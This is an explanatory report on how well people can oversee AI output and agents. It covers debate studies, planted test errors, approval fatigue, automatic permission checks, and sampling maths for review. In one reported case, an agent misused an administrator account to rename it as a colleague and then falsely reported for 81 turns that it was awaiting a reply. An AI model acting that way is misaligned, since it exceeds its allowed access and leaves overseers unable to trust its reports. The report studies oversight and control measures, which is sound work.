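Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was right most of the time, and chose questions so that its own answer was right in exactly three out of four. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They got 73% right, against 69% for the others, but the researchers found no reliable overall benefit, and neither group beat the model's 75%. The opposing arguments raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but also made people's stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

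A larger study is more favourable to debate, but its main result should be interpreted with care. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The main condition, a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced no improvement.

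With two possible answers, guessing is right 50% of the time. The debate group started below that, so some of its gain may only reflect people becoming less sure of a false belief. With about 90 judges in the group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Several AI models answered the same questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time, without a debate or any instruction to hold a false belief.

When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes after a debate and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion between the judges added nothing further, so a developer could get most of the benefit by collecting independent judgements.

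These results suggest that debate is a poor choice for routine review of a model that is usually right, since simply accepting the model's answer may be more accurate. Debate is mainly meant for supervising future models that know more than their judges and might argue for false answers, so nobody could safely accept their answers. It has some promise for this purpose because it helps most when the preferred answer is wrong. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites simulations in which debate and three other oversight methods worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger. And when both debaters are copies of one model, neither can expose a mistake that both believe.

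### Test errors, training and rotation

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to check that screeners are paying attention. A clinic could similarly plant known errors in drafted replies and count how many its staff catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's essay, recommends this to any executive who relies on human review.

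Planting errors in drafts could help the clinic measure what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can't learn from its ordinary records. It would also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers alert. If 1% of drafts are faulty and the clinic plants errors in another 5%, reviewers encounter errors about six times as often. The clinic could also tell staff which planted errors they missed. Most studies of people working with AI don't give participants this kind of feedback.

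Measuring one clinician's catch rate takes a long time. If a clinician catches a third of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is still about nine percentage points either way. A clinician who reviews 20 drafts a day, with one planted error in every 20, would need 100 working days to review those 100 errors. Ten clinicians together would need only two weeks, but the result would describe the team rather than any one person. The software must also stop every planted error that a reviewer misses, or the test could harm a patient.

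Planted errors may not resemble real ones either. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than a set of bugs ChatGPT had produced naturally, partly because the natural set contained only bugs that people had already caught. None of the trials described here tested whether routinely planting errors makes reviewers better.

Training is often recommended, but there is little evidence on how much it helps reviewers catch errors. The physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* all had at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. The cues still improved their scores, so training had left room for improvement. Neither this trial nor the team's earlier one had an untrained group, so they can't show how much the training helped. *Diagnostic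 reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limits with practice on a chatbot, and notes that little research has evaluated automation bias at that stage of training.

Recchia and colleagues' transcripts suggest that a course might teach reviewers to question the model in different ways and look for contradictions. Of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong by itself, participants answered 72 correctly. In 40 of those conversations, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. All participants had received advice on how to question the model, so the study can't show whether the advice helped. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no measurable difference.

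Rotation, in which reviewers regularly swap tasks, has even less direct support. None of the trials described here tested it on people reviewing a language model's output. Its rationale comes from older research on jobs such as watching radar screens, where people began to miss more signals within about half an hour. Attention may decline more slowly in people reading drafts, because they have more to do than people waiting for a rare blip. Rotation could also keep reviewers from learning where a particular model tends to fail. A clinic that already plants test errors could check whether attention declines by comparing the share caught at the start and end of a shift.

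## Can people supervise agents that act on their own?

A clinician can take as long as necessary to review a drafted reply, because nothing reaches the patient in the meantime. An agent's supervisor often has less time, because the software runs one command after another and some take effect immediately. Many developers therefore make the agent stop and ask for permission, but people are poor at judging a long series of such requests.

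### What changes when output becomes action

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account on the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A chatbot with the same confusion would have produced a wrong sentence, but the agent changed a shared record and relied on its mistake for the rest of the run.

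An agent's mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a run of 33 steps, that would put the mistake around step 6 and the visible failure around step 28. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

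The missed warnings may look more obvious in these figures than they were at the time. The annotator, an AI model called Claude, was looking for mistakes in runs that had already failed. Successful runs might also contain many ignored warnings.

Small error rates also matter more when a task has many connected steps. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never repaired a mistake would complete a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents repair some of their mistakes, which improves these odds, but a 1% error rate that is tolerable in a single draft may still be too high for each step of a long task.

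Restoring an agent to an earlier state often doesn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on the outside world, so the account would still have the wrong name.

The record of an agent's work is usually too long to read. Besides the result, it contains the model's written reasoning, its choice of tools, the settings it passed to them and the messages between components. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's researchers estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

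### Where a person can step in

Suppose a clinic's software sends some patients two reminders for one appointment, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent finds what look like duplicate entries in the appointment database. It plans to delete them, add a rule that blocks new ones, test the code and deploy it. But it treats any two appointments for the same patient on the same day as duplicates. Some patients have a blood test in the morning and see a doctor in the afternoon, and the agent's command would delete one of those appointments.

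| How the developer steps in | What the developer sees | Can they still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the plan | "Delete duplicate appointments" | Yes, if they ask what counts as a duplicate |
| Approves each step | The exact deletion command, among dozens of harmless ones | Yes, if they read it closely |
| Watches | A surprisingly large number of deletions | Only if the deletions happen slowly |
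| Interrupts | The same, or a complaint from the front desk | They can stop later steps, such as cancellation notices to patients |
| Reviews the result | Finished code that passes its tests | No, though a backup may restore the entries |

The passed tests are weak evidence here, because the faulty code will pass if the agent wrote them with the same definition of a duplicate. The plan is also weak evidence unless it spells out that definition. Yet *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that, of 17 experienced developers interviewed, some took passing tests as a guarantee of correct code and some took the plan as a faithful account of what the agent would do. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, so the study shows that these habits exist but not how common they are.

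The developers also set limits before the agent started, a step the table leaves out. Such limits might help the clinic most. If the agent can change only a copy of the database, the wrong deletion harms nobody unless a person later applies it to the real one.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before consequential actions, asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope, and letting the user pause the agent or take over. It also recommends deciding explicitly what oversight each kind of action needs, since payments and deletions may need different treatment. The clinic could let the agent read and edit code freely but hold any deletion of patient data until a person has seen the command, the number of entries and a sample of them. A receptionist looking at the sample might notice the problem faster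 than the developer, because receptionists book the double appointments.

### How supervising can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep supervising agents well. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents wear down the abilities their users need to supervise them.

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so and have a poorer sense of what it is doing. They then have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from running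 it manually that their successors may never acquire.

Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in four steps, and the evidence differs greatly between them.

**Approval fatigue.** Mitchell and colleagues claim that repeated requests wear down attention, based on software companies' own accounts and older research on bored supervisors of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence from an experiment with the company's coding agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would never run. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

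Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start. Even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the command, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. The testers were working on somebody else's project, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at risk.

People who supervise an automated system can lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and what that implies. The experimental evidence is mostly about older automation. For instance, Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that people who relied on an automated navigation aid understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once the aid failed. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely on interviews and personal accounts, including some from developers who felt distant from the code they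 had to review. The older findings plausibly extend to agents, but none of these accounts measures how long an agent's supervisor takes to regain control.

**Loss of skill.** The best-known measurement that Mitchell and colleagues cite is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after it, a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

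If software use caused the whole drop, doctors missed an adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared results over time, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The doctors may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to the software pointing things out. Either lost skill or less careful looking would lead to missed adenomas when the software is off. The study didn't involve a language model or an agent, and it can't show whether programmers lose the ability to find bugs at a similar rate.

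The evidence from programmers is mostly self-reported. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some said their skills were fading, which the company calls a "paradox of supervision" because checking the agent's code requires those same skills. Others weren't worried, and one thought the skills would return if needed. Some engineers deliberately solve problems without AI to stay sharp. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a brain-recording study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity, but connectivity doesn't measure how well someone can judge an essay.

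Mitchell and colleagues suggest that approvals given without reading could degrade the feedback used in training, though they have not measured this. A tired user might approve a plan without reading it, and the developer would count the approval as a success. Training would then favour whatever gets approved, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make it even easier to approve plans without reading them.

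Judging by Anthropic's figures, an approval might be worth little as feedback. Users approve 97% of ordinary permission requests, while the testers approved 86% of dangerous ones. If one group of people had produced both figures, an approval would raise the odds that a command was safe by only about 12% (0.97 ÷ 0.864 = 1.12). A refusal would be much more informative, since people would refuse dangerous commands about 4.5 times as often as ordinary ones. But the feedback loop would be weak if developers used approvals only alongside automatic tests or careful audits. The companies seldom publish how they combine these signals.

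People may learn to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. This difference makes supervision harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### How closely do people supervise agents now?

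Companies that deploy agents often limit how much they can do on their own. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the makers of 86 systems in regular or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 20 further case studies, 16 agents followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance.

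In the paper's survey, about 23 teams used human evaluation, often together with an AI judge. The paper reports this as 74% of the systems depending primarily on human evaluation, which overstates the result because only 31 people answered and they could choose several methods. These figures don't show how many errors people caught. The survey closed in October 2025, and its respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so it is weak evidence of how long agents run now.

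People are giving coding agents more freedom. In Anthropic's 2025 study of its own staff, the longest chain of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 in February 2025 to 21.2 in August, while the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Still, more than half of the people surveyed said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that outside users also loosen control as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these actions from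 limited context, so it could have missed a review that happened later.

People don't necessarily have less work when they approve fewer actions. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues report that employees responded with "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to see what the agents were doing. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

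The Korean summary adds that agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the 80% as the share of delays caused by waiting for people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, supports the Korean summary, since he understood the report to mean that agents wait for people longer than they work.

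Hochstein connects this to research from the 1980s, which found that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. He also notes that the report doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may cost the company very little, but a manager who treats the wait as waste will push people to answer faster and check less.

### Fewer approvals, better chosen

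One response is to ask people less often and only about things that deserve their attention. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest doing this by listing what an agent may do without asking, and by letting it finish a unit of work so that the user can judge related changes together.

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This is somewhat encouraging, because people seem to pay more attention to a plan, which concerns what they want, than to one command out of hundreds. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. No mistakes were planted in the plans, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

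If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, people would get far fewer requests. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions, or one in 125, can't be undone. Someone who now approves 250 actions a day would get two requests and could spend several minutes on each. But sorting the actions correctly is difficult. Deleting database entries is reversible if a recent backup exists, and a small edit to a dosage table is easy to undo but dangerous if nobody notices it.

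The timing of approvals also matters. The errors that Wang and colleagues traced usually entered early, so it makes sense to check the plan. But much of the evidence that would reveal an error appears only after the agent starts work. In the clinic, the agent might discover that hundreds of the supposed duplicates involve two different doctors. At a second checkpoint, just before the deletion, the developer could review whatever the agent has found that doesn't fit the plan.

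There is also evidence that involving people can improve an agent's results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents working together outperformed agents working alone. In these systems, people can contribute to the work as it proceeds, not just approve it. The advantage may shrink as agents improve, just as having people check answers has helped less with more accurate models.

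### Automatic limits in place of prompts

Software can also enforce limits that don't depend on anyone's attention. Some restrict what the agent can reach, and these work as well on the thousandth action as on the first. Pan and colleagues describe one agent that investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, and others that work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where their changes must pass checks before they take effect. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

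Other software checks each action before the agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic made such a check the default for many users of its coding agent. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had blocked 13.6% of the time:

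| | Testers refused | Testers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added almost nothing, partly because they approved nearly all of the commands that the check missed.

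This is strong evidence against routine prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but that doesn't easily explain a sevenfold difference. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

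Many users had stopped reading the permission prompts or had removed them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the agent's command-line version had created rules that approved some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automatic check, these users' commands would often have run unchecked.

An automatic check can't replace a person who knows what the work is for. The check might stop the clinic's agent from deleting patient data, but if the developer has asked the agent to remove duplicates, the deletion looks like part of the job. The command doesn't show that some patients come in twice in a day. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

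### Watching, with the power to interrupt

Experienced users of Anthropic's agent interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

That may be right, but interruptions could rise even if people corrected the agent less often overall. Users who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before it finishes. People also interrupt for different reasons. Claude analyzed 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow or doing too much.

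According to Anthropic's internal figures, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent also changed during this period, so the figures don't show that intervening less improved the results. They do suggest that a drop in interventions isn't always a sign of neglect.

A person watching an agent can prevent harm only if it happens slowly enough for them to step in. An attentive person has many chances to stop an agent that spends 40 minutes building on a wrong assumption, but a command that deletes 4,000 appointments may finish in a second. It makes sense to rely on watching to catch slow mistakes, and to limit actions that could cause fast, irreversible harm or require approval before they run.

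The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Anthropic's agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This means people don't have to watch it constantly, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. For example, an agent that has wrongly identified the duplicates has no obvious reason to ask about them.

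All of these arrangements leave people with fewer and harder decisions, which raises Bainbridge's problem again. A developer who sees two requests a day won't get approval fatigue but may gradually lose the knowledge needed to answer them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that nobody who benefits from an action's approval be the one to approve it. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, but warn that employers could misuse this data to rate their staff.

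The argument for practicing without AI is based on how skills fade in other jobs, not on trials with people who supervise agents. A large software company could run such a trial by having half of its developers write some code by hand every week and, after six months, comparing how many planted errors each group finds in an agent's work.

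## How much can people check as output grows?

A developer who gets two approval requests a day can study both, but clinicians at WashU and BJC HealthCare have to check AI-drafted replies to nearly 14,000 patient messages a day. Reviewers' working hours limit how many errors they can fix, and those hours don't increase when software produces output faster. Measuring how often the software is wrong is much easier, because a few hundred random checks give about as precise an estimate of the error rate for ten million outputs as for ten thousand.

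### The arithmetic of reading everything

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 500 hours, which is a full working day for about 63 people. If 5% of the outputs are wrong and reviewers fix 40% of the errors they read, they fix 200 of the day's 500 errors.

An employer who can afford only six reviewers can check about a tenth of the outputs. A random tenth contains about 50 errors, of which the reviewers fix about 20. If they instead checked a tenth that contained 60% of all the errors, they would fix about 120 of 300.

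| What people read | Full-time reviewers | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong outputs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Everything | 63 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| A random tenth | 6 | 20 | 29 | 509 |
| A tenth with 60% of the errors | 6 | 120 | 21 | 401 |

The last two columns assume that reviewers also spoil 3% of the correct outputs they read. Reading everything is then worse than reading nothing, because reviewers could spoil any of the 9,500 correct outputs. Full review would beat reviewing the well-chosen tenth only if reviewers spoiled fewer than about 0.9% of correct outputs, and it would still take ten times as many people.

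### How long does one check take?

Checking an output may take more than three minutes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system over about ten months. They took a median of 331 seconds to reply when starting from an AI draft and 355 seconds when starting from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. At 331 seconds each, 10,000 replies would take 115 people a full eight-hour day.

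The 24-second saving applied only to the drafts that people used, which were 19.4% of those they saw. They passed over about four drafts for every one they used, so spending more than about six seconds looking at each unused draft would have cancelled the saving. The drafts may not have caused the saving, since people chose which ones to use and may have picked those for easy messages.

The software also drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of the messages got no reply. Better prompts raised use of the drafts from 12% to 20%, but most drafts still added to what people had to look through. Across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent savings in measured time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. A hospital that only asks its staff whether drafts save time may therefore overestimate the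 savings.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a press release about the study by Seegmiller and colleagues, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid-reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that editing the draft's wording would not have produced.

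The study drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, but it didn't measure anyone's time. The researchers set aside 144,000 of them for training and tested drafts on several hundred other messages. An AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by sentence, and counted what the clinician would have to add or delete. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models cut this estimated editing by 25% to 26%.

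That result looks better when compared with people. One clinician's reply, treated as a draft for another, cut the estimated editing by only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently include different things in their replies, which means many of the edits are not corrections of mistakes.

Whether editing takes longer than writing probably depends on the draft. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, says in the release that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages. He thinks a draft may take more time than it saves if the physician has to change 75% of it, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30% needs changing. If careful editing takes as long as writing, a clinician can save time only by checking less carefully.

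### Choosing what to read

To find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the outputs, a clinic needs a signal that is available before checking and tends to differ between right and wrong outputs. The easiest to get is the model's own stated confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) compared it with alternatives on the records of 136 patients, from which a model had to work out each patient's successive lines of treatment. The aim was to reduce the share of remaining errors to 5%.

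With random selection, people had to review 81.9% of patients to reach that target. Starting with the cases in which the model was least confident reduced this to 62.2%, and the paper's selection method reduced it to 44.6%. Even if people had known exactly which cases were wrong, they would have had to review 29.8%. Good selection can let people skip correct outputs, but they still have to read the wrong ones, so it saves the most work when errors are rare.

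Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how much the quality of the confidence signal matters. They gave 16 AI systems 750 audit questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a person, and the rest would count without review:

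reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An arrangement passed only if they could be 95% confident that its reliability was at least 76%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to pass, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At 10,000 outputs a day and three minutes per review, that difference is six full-time reviewers.

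Across the 16 systems, accuracy and the quality of the confidence signal were almost unrelated, so a company that compares models only by accuracy would miss this problem. The number of confidence levels a system uses also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only workable threshold was one that sent every case to a person.

No one reviewed the cases that fell below the thresholds. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of them right, which looks optimistic compared with the measured catch rates. If the two systems were about as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, GPT-5.4 was already right in roughly 64% of the cases below its threshold, and Sonnet 5 in 46%. Reviewers who corrected 40% of the wrong answers and introduced errors into 3% of the right ones would end up with about 77% and 66% of those cases right. Neither arrangement would then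 have passed, because they needed at least 80.5% and 67.7%.

### Why confident errors escape

Between 16% and 26% of the answers in each system's more confident half were wrong. If people check only the answers with low confidence, they will see few or none of these errors. A model may be confident because it lacks the fact that would reveal its mistake, such as a stomach bleed that a patient mentioned only by phone.

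If people read only low-confidence outputs, they find errors only there, so the clinic's records can make the confidence signal look more reliable than it is.

To guard against this, the clinic can have its reviewers spend some of their time on a random sample of the outputs that nobody would otherwise read. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the 9,000 that the signal does not flag contain 200 errors, or 2.2%. Reading 100 of them a day would uncover about one error a day, which hardly reduces the total. But after 20 working days, the reviewers would have found about 18, enough to show that the signal misses a substantial number.

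How much an output needs checking depends on how harmful an error would be as well as how likely it is. A reply about chest pain with a 2% chance of error may need a clinician's attention more than an appointment notice with a 20% chance.

### What can a sample certify?

Suppose reviewers check *n* random outputs and find nothing wrong. The error rate may still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate is *p* and reviewers notice every error, the chance that they find none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when:

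*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

So 300 reviews without an error show, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of outputs are wrong. If reviewers notice only a share *c* of the errors they read, each review uncovers an error with probability *p* × *c*, and the limit becomes:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *c*)

| Reviews without an error | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers notice everything | If they notice 40% of errors |
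|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The total number of outputs doesn't appear in either formula, so sampling still works when output grows. But people can correct only the outputs they sample. If 1% of 10,000 daily outputs are wrong, about 100 wrong ones still go out each day.

A sample is still useful if reviewers find errors in it. If they notice every error, finding one raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and finding two raises it to about 6.3 ÷ *n*.

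The harder problem is that a clinic seldom knows *c*. It can estimate *c* by planting errors or by having two physicians check the same outputs independently. Suppose the second physician finds eight errors, and the first found four of those. This suggests a *c* of about one half for the first physician. The estimate will be too high if both tend to overlook the same errors.

### Utah's staged review

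A prescribing pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI system has been able to issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

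If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases and hasn't missed any, the error rate is probably below 3%. If the physician notices only 40% of errors, the rate could be as high as 7.5%. After 500 cases with no errors found, these upper limits fall to 0.6% and 1.5%. That may be good enough for a cream that might irritate the skin, but for a drug that can kill, a state would want a much lower limit, which would take thousands of reviews to establish.

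These limits also apply only if later patients resemble the first 500 and the company doesn't change the model. The weekly sample has to detect such changes, and a larger sample would detect them sooner. If it contained 20 prescriptions and the physician noticed 40% of errors, then after a jump in the error rate to 5%, the physician would find one error every two and a half weeks on average.

More reviews won't help with errors that the physician can't see. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the software and the physician may both miss a problem with the prescription. For this type of error *c* is close to zero, so even thousands of reviews that found none would be weak evidence that such errors are rare. Asking patients a few weeks later how the treatment went would probably reveal more.

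### The price of expert labels

Even checking a sample can be expensive when the reviewers are experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label data. At that rate, an output that takes three minutes to review costs $25, and reviewing 10,000 outputs a day would cost $250,000 a day. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, oncologists who notice 40% of errors would have to review 7,500 outputs without finding an error, which would cost $187,500. The developer would have to pay again after any major change to the model.

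Unell and colleagues found a way to use fewer human labels for a related task, estimating how closely an AI judge's scores match those of human raters. Their method has other AI models score all the texts and draws 20 random subsets. It then selects the subset on which the judge agrees with these models about as much as it does on all the texts, and people label only that subset. This reduced the labels needed by 32.5% and saved up to $1,042 on one medical dataset.

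The method accepts some bias to reduce its average error. It may therefore suit a developer who wants a good estimate on a small budget, but it doesn't provide the guarantee a regulator could get from a random sample.

### Does review turn nominal when volume exceeds capacity?

In August 2026, Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argued that human review becomes nominal once there is persistently too much to review. People keep approving outputs but no longer examine them properly. Let *V* be the number of outputs in a period, *L* the time that one proper review takes, and *C* the reviewers' available time. Proper review of everything is possible only if:

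*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Naito shows that if the workload grows by a constant percentage each year while review capacity grows by a constant amount, the workload must eventually exceed capacity. When the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years, and reading only a tenth of the outputs delays it by about nine years. The conclusion does not hold if capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the workload, as it might if better tools keep making reviewers faster.

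Patent offices provide some evidence for the argument. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, a smaller share of which were valid. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But Naito takes the claim about nominal review from earlier work and calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis.

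Reviewers with twice as much work as they can handle could read half of it properly and leave the rest, or skim all of it. An office that openly leaves half unread at least knows which outputs nobody has checked.

### A company that doubled its output

If Naito's argument is right, each piece of work should get less review as output rises. A software company's records allow a partial test. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

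| | Change |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer | 2.1 times as many |
| Pull requests in total | 3.1 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% → 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer commented | 39% → 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% → 84% |
| Share that reversed an earlier change | Slightly lower |

People did review and comment on a smaller share of pull requests, as Naito's argument implies. If the figures share roughly the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%). But people also commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before (3.1 × 21% ÷ 39%), so they had not stopped reviewing properly. People already approved about half of all pull requests without comment before the surge, so excessive volume can't be the only reason they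 do this.

The company kept pace mainly by having work bypass human reviewers. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The overall delay fell in 2026 because fewer pull requests went through human review.

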